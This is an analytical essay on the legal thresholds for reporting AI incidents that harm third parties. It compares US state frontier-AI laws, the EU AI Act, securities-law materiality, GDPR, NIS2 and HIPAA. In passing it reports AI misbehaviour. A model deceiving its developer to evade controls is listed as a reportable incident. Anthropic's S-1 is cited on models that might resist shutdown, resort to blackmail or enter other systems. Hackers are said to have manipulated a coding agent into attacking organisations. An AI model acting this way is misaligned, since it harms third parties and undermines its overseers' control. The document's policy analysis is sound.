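# Reporting thresholds for AI incidents that harm third parties

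## What an incident-reporting duty is made of

An incident-reporting duty legally requires a company to tell a public authority that something has gone wrong. In the United States, operators of nuclear plants, airlines, railways and dams have such duties. Lawmakers have also written them for artificial intelligence in China (2023), the European Union (in the AI Act of 2024), California and New York (2025), and Illinois (2026). Each duty has a reporting threshold, the set of conditions an event must meet before the company has to report it.

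*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts a $25.6 million financial scam among the harms that general-purpose AI has already helped to cause. General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the language models behind chatbots. Does the company that built the system the criminals used have to tell anyone about the scam?

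### From event to report

The new state laws almost certainly would not require a report of the scam. A company has a duty to report an event only if the law covers the company, the event is of the right type, the harm is severe enough and closely enough tied to the AI system, and the company knows about the event. The law also sets a deadline and specifies who receives the report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has all of these parts, which makes it convenient for working through the scam.

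An incident-reporting duty applies only to certain companies, and AI products usually involve several. The developer (the EU Act's word is "provider") builds the model or system, and the deployer uses it in its own work, as a bank does with a customer-service chatbot. The Illinois Act binds only developers that train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. (In that Act, "deploy" instead refers to a developer making a model available to others.) If the criminals used a small voice generator, the Illinois Act requires no report.

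Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread along the supply chain, and compare this to pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and medical laboratories all contribute to the reporting system. A duty on developers alone would not cover a hospital that treated someone who was harmed. Illinois slightly narrows this gap by requiring its emergency management agency to set up a reporting channel that the public can also use. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* has the same feature, but reporting by the public is voluntary under both.

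If the model was big enough, the next test is the type of event, which laws define quite differently. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report "illegal content", so the trigger is what the system produced. In the EU, the trigger is the harm. Illinois, like California and New York, has a closed list of four events. Fraud qualifies only through another defined term, catastrophic risk, and only where the model acts without meaningful human supervision. People ran this scam using AI, so it does not meet the Illinois test.

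It would fail on severity as well. Harm from a catastrophic risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The scam came to about a fortieth of that. (The bar is not this high for everything on the list: if a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured as a result, that is enough.)

A reporting duty also specifies the causal link between the model and the harm. The Illinois wording requires the model to "materially contribute", while other definitions require only an indirect connection. If a model helps a fraudster, it is debatable whether it materially contributed to the loss, but it clearly led to the loss indirectly.

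Finally, the company has to know about the incident. An Illinois developer must report once it has learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident (the state laws' name for a reportable event) has occurred. A fraud victim goes to the police and the bank, and may not know which model the criminals used, so the developer could easily never hear of the fraud.

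An event must pass every test, so several moderately strict tests combine into a very strict threshold. If each of the five tests let through 80% of events, independently of the others, only about a third of events would reach the regulator (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real tests overlap, so this is only a rough guide. Relaxing one test may also have no effect. If Illinois cut its $1 billion figure to $10 million, the scam would still go unreported because people supervised it.

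An incident-reporting duty also sets a deadline and a recipient. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report and California gives them 15 days, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and all three states require notice within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour notice goes to the police or a public safety agency. The ordinary report goes to the emergency management office in California, to the emergency management office and the Attorney General in Illinois, and to an office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

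In the EU, incident reports normally go to a national authority. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act so that, with some exceptions, companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model now report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Office passes the information on to the national authority.

The required report may contain little detail. An Illinois developer must give the agency the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a much fuller template for mandatory reports, covering the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected and the circumstances.

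### Whose harm, and why a company might keep quiet

Third-party harm is harm to anyone other than the developer, its owners, its lenders and its staff. Owners and lenders have securities law to keep them informed, and staff have workplace-safety reporting, which is one of the nine US regimes Wei and Heim studied. Third parties include the AI system's users as well as the public, such as a stranger whom a fraudster deceives.

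Counting harm to users may seem odd, since they are customers who have a contract, can complain or sue, and can switch suppliers. Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. One might think the company and its supplier should settle such a case between themselves.

There are two problems with that. A customer sees only its own loss, so it cannot tell an isolated accident from a fault that is hitting hundreds of firms the same week, but the supplier can. Many users also have no contract with the developer, because they reach the model through an employer's software or another company's app. Including them would bring in more small complaints, but the severity test is meant to exclude those.

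A company that counts only its own gains and losses will not report harm to others unless a law requires it. In the scam, the victim lost $25.6 million and the model's developer, as far as one can tell, lost nothing. A report would have exposed the developer to questions from officials and perhaps a lawsuit, while any benefit, such as a warning to other firms or a repair to the model, would have gone mostly to people who pay the developer nothing for it. Governor J.B. Pritzker made a political version of this argument when he signed the Illinois law, saying that without guardrails a few actors could "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald.

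A developer that sells to banks has a good reason to warn them about fraud, but that reason gets weaker the less connected the victims are to its customers.

Penalties are of limited help. Under the Illinois Act a first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a company counts as a "large" frontier developer. Fines can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary reporting channel stops working if people expect a fine for what they report, and they find that few systems are built both for learning from accidents and for holding companies to account. The EU wants its reporting duty to do both, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks and accountability as aims of that duty.

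### Incident, hazard and near miss

The laws define "incident" differently. A common reference point is a set of definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposed these definitions, drawing on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

An AI incident, in their scheme, is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm. The harm can be of four kinds:

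- injury or other harm to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss counts as harm to property, and misuse counts as use, so the $25.6 million scam is an AI incident, though no developer has to report it in Illinois. A serious AI incident causes more severe harm of the same kinds, such as a death. Perset and Aranda allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one.

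The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident but has not done so. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. If a clerk had noticed the fraud and refused to pay, the OECD would have recorded a hazard instead of an incident. Wei and Heim call a near miss an incident and use "hazard" for a dangerous condition in the system before anything has happened. Anyone comparing proposals has to check which definitions they use, because "all incidents" includes near misses under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's. One of the four critical safety incidents in the state laws, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, need not have hurt anyone. The OECD would class that deception as a hazard until it caused harm.

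The OECD's definitions do not bind companies. Each country decides which incidents and hazards should be reported. In its draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) says it intends to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". A country could copy the OECD's definitions exactly and still receive hardly any reports if its law covered only a handful of companies.

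### Regulators and the public

The state laws separate reporting to a regulator from disclosure to the public. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records law. The public instead gets an anonymous, aggregated annual summary, starting in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois. CalMatters, a news site that covers California politics, noted that people may therefore learn that models have acted without human direction, but not which models.

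The case for secrecy is that a frank report may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that others could exploit. But secrecy also disadvantages third parties, such as the firm that lost its code, which cannot look up whether the same tool has done this before.

Regulators also receive some information that isn't triggered by an incident. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* reproduces one such rule, which requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers inform the public separately, mainly through safety frameworks and the transparency reports they post when they release a model.

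### What applies on 6 December 2026

California's is the only one of the three state laws in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk explains that New York's reporting duty applies to all frontier developers, not just the large ones.

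Illinois's incident-reporting duty appears to begin in 2027. The bill's text sets a 2028 start for the safety framework and the audits but no delayed start for incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which describes the Act as signed, also gives 1 January 2027 as the law's effective date and mentions 2028 only for frameworks and audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, lists incident reporting among the obligations that begin in 2028.

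The EU has two reporting duties that take effect on different dates. One, in Article 55 of the AI Act, covers providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these providers' obligations apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine them from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Arendt.

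Article 73 covers high-risk systems. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed the sections of the Act that classify and regulate high-risk systems but did not mention Article 73's own start date. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it has no practical effect until the classification rules apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the high-risk rules in December 2027 and August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems sold before the December 2027 date come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

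| Rule | Who must report | Applies from | On 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Not yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (older models: 2 August 2027) | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
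| EU AI Act, Article 73, uses listed in Annex III | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 in practice | No practical effect yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, products covered by Annex I | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 in practice | No practical effect yet |

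## Materiality to investors and the harms it leaves out

Federal securities law required American public companies to disclose some kinds of bad news long before states passed laws on AI. Its threshold is materiality to investors, which a fact meets if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Harm to third parties meets this threshold only if it matters to the company's investors, and at a very large company even serious harm may not.

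### What makes a fact material

The definition comes from a lawsuit over the sale of TSC Industries to National Industries. TSC asked its shareholders to approve the sale, and one of them, Northway, sued over what TSC had left out of its statement. TSC had reported an investment bank's favourable opinion of the deal but omitted unfavourable information in a letter from the same bank. It also omitted recent purchases of National's shares that suggested manipulation. The appeals court found these facts material because a reasonable shareholder "might consider" them important.

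In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected a looser test that treated a fact as material if a shareholder might consider it important. The justices feared that companies would protect themselves by burying shareholders in trivial information. They required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable investor would see the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available, which includes what investors already know. If investors know that chatbots sometimes give bad medical advice, another case may not be material, even if the patient is seriously harmed.

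When a company first hears of a problem, it often can't tell how bad the problem will get. The leading case on uncertain events is the Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988), which applied the same definition to Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was. It argued that such talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that argument and told courts to weigh the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company, without giving a formula or minimum percentage. A one-in-ten chance of an event that would transform the company can therefore be material, while a near-certain but trivial event is not.

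A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The justices noted in the same case that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. That duty usually arises because a rule requires the company to disclose the fact, or because something the company has already said would be misleading without it.

By a long-standing rule of thumb, accountants could ignore an error smaller than about 5 per cent of earnings. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) warned them not to rely on such figures alone, because a tiny misstatement might, for instance, turn a loss into a profit or hide an illegal payment. The bulletin covers errors in financial statements, and its text in the Federal Register (1999) says it does not give definitive guidance for other contexts, but the idea that size alone does not settle materiality has spread well beyond accounting.

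*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) is the Supreme Court case closest to an AI product that injures its users. Matrixx, which made the cold remedy Zicam, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports could not matter to investors until they showed a statistically significant risk. As the law firm Proskauer explains, the Court rejected that rule and applied the total-mix test. The shareholders had alleged that Zicam brought in about 70 per cent of the company's sales. A large drug company with the same injured patients and dozens of bigger products would have had a much better argument for not disclosing the reports.

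### Two hundred injuries at a large company

Suppose an AI product seriously injures 200 people, about four times the casualty threshold in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The hypothetical company behind it has annual revenue of $50 billion and annual profit of $10 billion. Its lawyers think one in five of the injured will win compensation, averaging $1 million each, so the company expects to pay 200 × 0.2 × $1 million = $40 million.

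For a company with $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit, a $40 million bill is 0.08 per cent of revenue and 0.4 per cent of profit. The bill would have to reach $500 million to cross the threshold of 5 per cent of profit that accountants use for materiality.

Two disclosure rules might still apply, but neither helps much. Form 8-K, on which companies report important events between their periodic reports, has no item for a product that injures people. Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for disclosures outside the financial statements, does cover lawsuits, but it generally exempts claims for damages worth no more than 10 per cent of the company's current assets. If this company has current assets of $20 billion, it could leave out a $2 billion claim. (For environmental cases in which a government is a party, the line is a potential penalty of $300,000, which a company can choose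 to raise to $1 million at most.)

The company could reasonably decide that the event is immaterial. But under *Basic* it also has to consider what might happen next, and a few more facts could change that conclusion.

| What else is true | Invented assumption | Expected loss | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One in five of the injured wins $1 million | $40 million in compensation | 0.08% |
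| Customers lose trust | 1% of sales go to competitors for a year | $500 million in sales | 1% |
| The fault is widespread | 25% chance of 20,000 more such injuries | $1 billion in compensation | 2% |
| Regulators step in | 10% chance of a one-year ban on a product with $15 billion in sales | $1.5 billion in sales | 3% |

The averages probably understate how material the last two rows are. A reasonable investor would want to know about a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 per cent of revenue, even though the expected loss is 3 per cent. The company's own statements also matter, because if it has told investors that the product is safe, repeating that after the injuries would expose it to a fraud claim.

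The 200 people have the same injuries in every row, and only the damage to the company varies. At a firm with annual revenue of $200 million, the $40 million alone would be a fifth of revenue and plainly material. Under impact materiality, a test of how severely a company affects people, the firm's revenue would make no difference.

Harm that is hard to trace looks even less material to investors. If injured people struggle to show which model was involved and only one in twenty wins compensation, the company's expected payout falls to $10 million, even though the harm is the same.

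### The record of Item 1.05

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K covers one kind of incident that AI companies face, cybersecurity incidents. The SEC added it in 2023, effective 18 December. According to the law firm Hunton, a public company must disclose such an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely impact on the company itself.

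The definition of a "cybersecurity incident" excludes most AI harms, whether or not they are material. It covers unauthorised occurrences that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. When a chatbot persuades a user to undergo a dangerous treatment, nothing unauthorised has occurred in this sense. The definition probably also excludes criminals' use of a model to break into other firms' networks, because the endangered systems are not the developer's.

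By two separate counts, fewer than 1% of the roughly 4,700 companies on US exchanges have filed one of these reports. Debevoise, a law firm that tracks them, had counted 29 companies with an Item 1.05 filing by 21 May 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). It had also counted 50 companies that used Item 8.01, a voluntary item for other events, including five that had also filed under Item 1.05. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, found 54 reports from 36 companies by 12 November 2025. Block counted more companies at an earlier date, so the two counts must follow different rules. Some of Block's repeat filings (UnitedHealth has three) are probably updates on a single incident.

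More companies disclose cybersecurity incidents only under voluntary items than under the mandatory Item 1.05. *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range*, a data vendor's table, includes 31 companies that disclosed an incident between 1 March and 18 August 2026. Thirteen used Item 1.05 at some point and the other 18 used only voluntary items. One of the thirteen, the medical-device maker Stryker, reported a disruption to its global operations under the voluntary Item 8.01 in March and confirmed four weeks later that it was material.

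Companies also classify similar harm to third parties differently. In June, hackers attacked a law firm that worked for Navient, a student-loan company, and exposed borrowers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Navient declared the breach material. SR Bancorp's customers had the same kinds of data exposed through an accounting firm, but SR Bancorp reported that under the voluntary item. The number of people affected may explain the difference. Bitcoin Depot judged the theft of about $3.7 million of its own Bitcoin to be material, although the thieves had not touched its customer platforms.

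One of the thirteen is an AI incident. CB Financial, the owner of Community Bank, learned on 5 May that customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers had ended up in an unauthorised AI application. The incident did not disrupt operations, but two days later CB Financial declared it material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. So a company can treat harm to customers as material without first putting a dollar figure on it.

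In a May 2024 statement, which Debevoise (2025) summarises, SEC staff encouraged companies to look beyond their financial results when judging whether an incident is material, and to consider reputation, customer relations, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. They also asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they have found to be material.

After the first year of filings, Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave only minimal detail.

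Item 1.05 appears to have remained unchanged through 2026, although banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to repeal it. The closest official suggestion to repeal seems to be from Commissioner Mark Uyeda, who would simplify the separate annual cybersecurity disclosure, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

The SEC's disclosure rules may change, however. In January its chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of all of Regulation S-K and asked the public how to stop the rules compelling companies to disclose immaterial information (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). In May the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). An injury not reported on Form 8-K could then take longer to appear in a company's filings. Another proposal would give every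 newly listed company at least five years of lighter requirements.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public, and it must describe "risk factors", which are things that could hurt the investment. Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, a rival in AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

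In the filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing also describes models that might resist shutdown, resort to blackmail or get into other companies' systems against a user's intentions. Anthropic adds that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that its insurance might not be adequate.

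But these warnings tend to end with the effect on Anthropic, as the form requires. According to the filing, if models develop too fast for adequate safety measures, that could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and hurt the business. An accident with another developer's model could also damage the industry's reputation. Investors can learn from this what kinds of harm might cost Anthropic money, but a hospital or a bank learns little about how often such harm happens.

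NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing does include at least one real attack on third parties. In September 2025, Anthropic says, Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few. Securities law gives companies a reason to include such cases. A federal appeals court held in 2023, in a case against Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. However, Anthropic had already published an account of the campaign in November 2025, nearly a year before the S-1.

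The accountants' 5 per cent threshold would also help little in Anthropic's case. The company had $16.3 billion in revenue and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The hypothetical $40 million bill would be about 0.25 per cent of that revenue and 0.05 per cent of the loss.

### Should lawmakers rely on securities law?

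There is a good case for using investor materiality as the threshold for reporting AI incidents. The Supreme Court has kept one definition of materiality for fifty years, and companies already have lawyers and auditors who apply it every day. Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that experts, including the former SEC chief accountant behind the staff's 1999 bulletin, thought the guidance had held up well. By contrast, nobody yet knows how a court will read "materially contribute" in the Illinois Act.

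Shareholders, like the SEC, can enforce securities law. Under *Basic*, investors who sue over a false statement don't have to prove individually that they relied on it, because courts presume that the share price reflected it. That makes large class actions possible. If a company worth $500 billion lost 2 per cent of its value when the truth came out, investors would lose $10 billion, and their claims could far exceed the $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois. Investors' court filings are also public, whereas California and Illinois keep incident reports confidential.

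One argument is that harm to third parties becomes material sooner at an AI developer than at an ordinary company, because the developer's value depends on the continued trust of the public and governments. Anthropic's S-1 describes roughly this dependence. On this view, an incident that injured 200 people would be material almost automatically, because of how customers and regulators might respond.

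The cyber record gives some reason to doubt this. Block measured share prices from the day before an Item 1.05 filing to five trading days after it, and found that they fell by an average of 3.07 per cent. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49 per cent, while those in larger companies rose 0.43 per cent. The sample is small, and Block did not subtract movements in the wider market. People may also blame a company less for a break-in than for a product that injures them. Still, most of the companies had judged these incidents material, and investors in the larger ones seem, on average, to have been unconcerned. Anthropic could be worth more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News, which would put it well within the larger group.

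Enforcement of Item 1.05 has also been weak so far. By May 2026 the SEC had brought no case over a late or inadequate filing, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The site expected one in 2026 or 2027 and cited the SEC's 2023 lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds as a precedent, but the SEC dropped that lawsuit in November 2025. The SEC's 2024 settlements concerned conduct from before the new rules, according to JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates*.

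Even a successful case would compensate the wrong people from the point of view of third parties. Damages go to investors who bought or sold at the wrong price, and the injured have to bring their own claims. Current shareholders may even prefer silence, because publicity brings in the lawsuits and lost customers that make the event expensive. (California's frontier law goes the other way and leaves losses in the value of shares out of its count of property damage.)

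Congress could fix part of this by adding an item for AI injuries to Form 8-K. It did something similar for mines in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires mining companies to report certain federal safety orders on the form, including those over an imminent danger, whether or not they are material. The SEC is unlikely to add an AI item on its own. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules, partly because they "stray well beyond the policy concerns of the federal securities laws", according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. Uyeda supported the move and said that Congress would have to tell the SEC explicitly if it wanted the agency to regulate "non-financial issues". Harm to users would probably count as a non-financial issue unless it affected the company's accounts.

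Finally, most of these duties do not apply to private companies. A company normally files Form 8-K only after it registers its shares with the SEC. The anti-fraud rule does cover private share sales, but it protects only the buyers and sellers. Anthropic was still private when it detected the hacking campaign in September 2025, so securities law did not require it to file a Form 8-K or otherwise tell the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, which became public almost five months later. OpenAI also has lawyers working on a listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, but a developer can stay private for as long as it can raise money privately.

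## Thresholds based on harm to affected people

Several laws already require companies to judge an incident by its effect on other people. They include EU laws on sustainability reporting, personal data, cybersecurity and finance, US law on health records, and Chinese law on cyber incidents. None of these laws is mainly about harm from an AI model's answers, but together they contain most of the known ways to set a threshold based on harm to others.

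These thresholds differ in how much they leave to the company's judgement. A general test of severity can cover harms that nobody foresaw, but the company applying it will often prefer to conclude that it does not have to report. Numerical thresholds are easier to check, but they only work for harms that can be counted.

### Severity without numbers

The closest counterpart to investor materiality is impact materiality, which comes from EU sustainability law. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires large companies to report every year on their effects on workers, customers, communities and the environment. Under the accompanying standards, a company must cover a topic if its operations, products or suppliers have a material impact on people or the environment. For harm that has already happened, this depends on severity, which has three parts:

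- scale, or how grave the harm is;
- scope, or how widespread it is, such as the number of people it reaches;
- irremediable character, or how far anyone can restore the affected people to their earlier position.

Under the EU's test, the scale of a harm, its scope or the difficulty of remedying it can each be enough to make it severe. For harm that might happen, a company also weighs likelihood, but severity takes precedence where human rights are at stake. The EU took the three criteria for severity from the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

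The hypothetical company's AI product seriously injured 200 people, so the scale of the harm is high. If some injuries are permanent, its irremediable character is high too. The scope may be tiny compared with 100 million users, but one characteristic is enough. Milder harm is harder to classify. If a chatbot gives two million people slightly wrong tax advice and most can correct their returns, the scope is large but the scale and irremediable character are low. Companies could disagree in good faith about that case because the standards set no numerical threshold for any of the three characteristics.

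Under "double materiality", a company assesses each topic both for harm to others and for effects on its own finances. It has to report a topic that passes either test, so harm to others can be reportable even when it costs the company little.

Double materiality has survived the EU's recent cutbacks, known as Omnibus I, but far fewer companies now have to apply it. The cutbacks are in force, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued*. The reporting duty now covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The Commission's original proposal would have removed about 80 per cent of the companies previously covered, and the final law set a higher turnover threshold. A 2025 directive had already given companies that had not started reporting two more years. In December 2025, EFRAG, which drafts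 the standards, proposed a much shorter version that also kept both materiality tests. Most leading AI developers have parent companies outside the EU, which have to report only if they have more than €450 million of turnover inside the EU and a sizeable subsidiary or branch there.

Impact materiality would need two additions before it could serve as a threshold for AI incidents. One is a triggering event, because companies use the test to choose topics for an annual report. An injury in January 2027 might not be reported until the spring of 2028. The other is a severity scale that different companies would apply in the same way, which is hard to write for AI. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tried a scale with quantified levels on two cases of diffuse harm, non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither case reached Level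 4, "severe", in any single category, although regulators had treated both as severe. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. Existing scales also describe distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity poorly.

### Risk to people's rights and freedoms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives companies more guidance. Its reporting rules cover personal data breaches, which are security failures that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data or to unauthorised access to it. Under Article 33, the organisation in control of the data must tell the national data-protection authority unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, unless the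 data were encrypted or the organisation has since removed that risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

The GDPR's preamble gives examples of possible harms to people, including discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, companies should consider how sensitive the data are, how easily someone could identify the people affected, how many there are and whether they are vulnerable. There is no minimum number of people. A leaked psychiatric file can create a high risk even if it concerns only one patient, and the theft of a well-encrypted backup covering a million people may create almost no risk if the key was not stolen.

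A company must report a breach unless it can show that a risk is unlikely, so uncertain cases generally have to be reported. If it does not report the breach, it must still keep a record of it, which the authority can inspect.

The EU may reverse that presumption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed raising the threshold for notifying the authority to match the one for notifying individuals, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. Companies would report only a breach "likely to result in a high risk", and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72 (LexBlog, 2025).

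This is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps both the high-risk threshold and the longer deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In March, EU leaders wanted all pending simplification packages agreed by the end of 2026, but Lewis Silkin now gives the target as the end of 2027, so the present threshold will probably last for some time.

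Under the change, organisations would no longer have to tell regulators about breaches that pose some risk to people but are not likely to pose a high one. Suppose a clinic emails 300 patients' names and appointment times to the wrong company, which promises to delete them. The clinic could hardly show that a risk is unlikely, but it might reasonably decide that a high risk is not likely. It currently has to notify the authority, but under the proposal it would only have to record the breach internally.

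In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the higher threshold. They said it would cut paperwork "without affecting the protection of individuals' personal data", according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. The duty to warn individuals would stay the same. But an authority that learns of a breach can overrule the company's risk assessment and order it to warn people. If the two thresholds were identical, a company that wrongly judged the risk to be moderate would tell neither the authority nor the patients, and the authority would be much less likely to catch the mistake.

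Official lists could make such mistakes rarer. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would have the EDPB publish one list of circumstances in which a high risk is likely and another in which it is not. The EDPB would have nine months to produce the lists and would review them at least every three years.

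The GDPR test already applies when a chatbot shows one user another user's messages, because that is a data breach, but not when it recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. To cover the second case, lawmakers would have to replace the breach with another trigger, such as a harmful answer or an action the user did not authorise. The company would also need to know something about the people at risk. A bank that loses customer files knows whose they were, but a developer whose model runs inside other companies' apps may not know who received a dangerous answer or whether they were ill.

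The GDPR's phrase "rights and freedoms" is easier to apply to AI than it looks. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act's trigger for fundamental-rights infringements because a developer would have to list every relevant legal obligation, decide what infringes each one and find signs of infringement in its own data. Companies avoid most of that work under the GDPR because they estimate what might happen to people and do not have to establish that anyone broke another law.

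### Considerable damage to others

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive of 2022, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. They must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to their services or financial loss to themselves. They must also report an incident that affects or could affect other people or companies "by causing considerable material or non-material damage". This applies even if the victims are not customers and the harm does not involve personal data. If a hospital's supplier goes offline and surgeons cancel operations, the harm to patients is enough to require a report, even if the supplier loses almost nothing.

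The directive does not define "considerable", and each member state applies it through national law. The Commission has therefore added detail for some digital businesses, including cloud providers, search engines and social networks. For all of them, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause a death or considerable damage to someone's health. A financial loss to the business itself also counts if it exceeds €500,000 or 5 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a cloud provider, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes is enough.

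However, NIS2 defines an incident narrowly, as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of a network service. The $25.6 million scam surely caused considerable damage to the company that paid, but the AI system the criminals used was presumably working as its developer intended. If a model gives patients bad advice, its integrity has probably been compromised if an attacker corrupted it, but probably not if it was poorly trained, even though patients who follow the advice are harmed equally in both cases.

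To use NIS2's test for AI, lawmakers would have to include harm caused by error or misuse while a system is running normally. They would also need to define "considerable" for damage other than death and injury. Without a definition, a developer could decide that a $50,000 fraud against a pensioner was not considerable because the sum was small, or that it was considerable because the pensioner had no other savings.

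### The 500-person line

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. An unauthorised use or disclosure of unsecured patient data counts as a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, it must consider what the data were, who received them, whether that person saw them and how far it has reduced the risk.

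The organisation must notify every affected patient, however few there are. If a breach affects 500 or more patients, the organisation must also tell the federal health department without waiting for the end of the year, and the department lists the breach on a public website. The organisation can report smaller breaches to the department together once a year. If more than 500 of the affected patients live in one state, it must also tell the media there.

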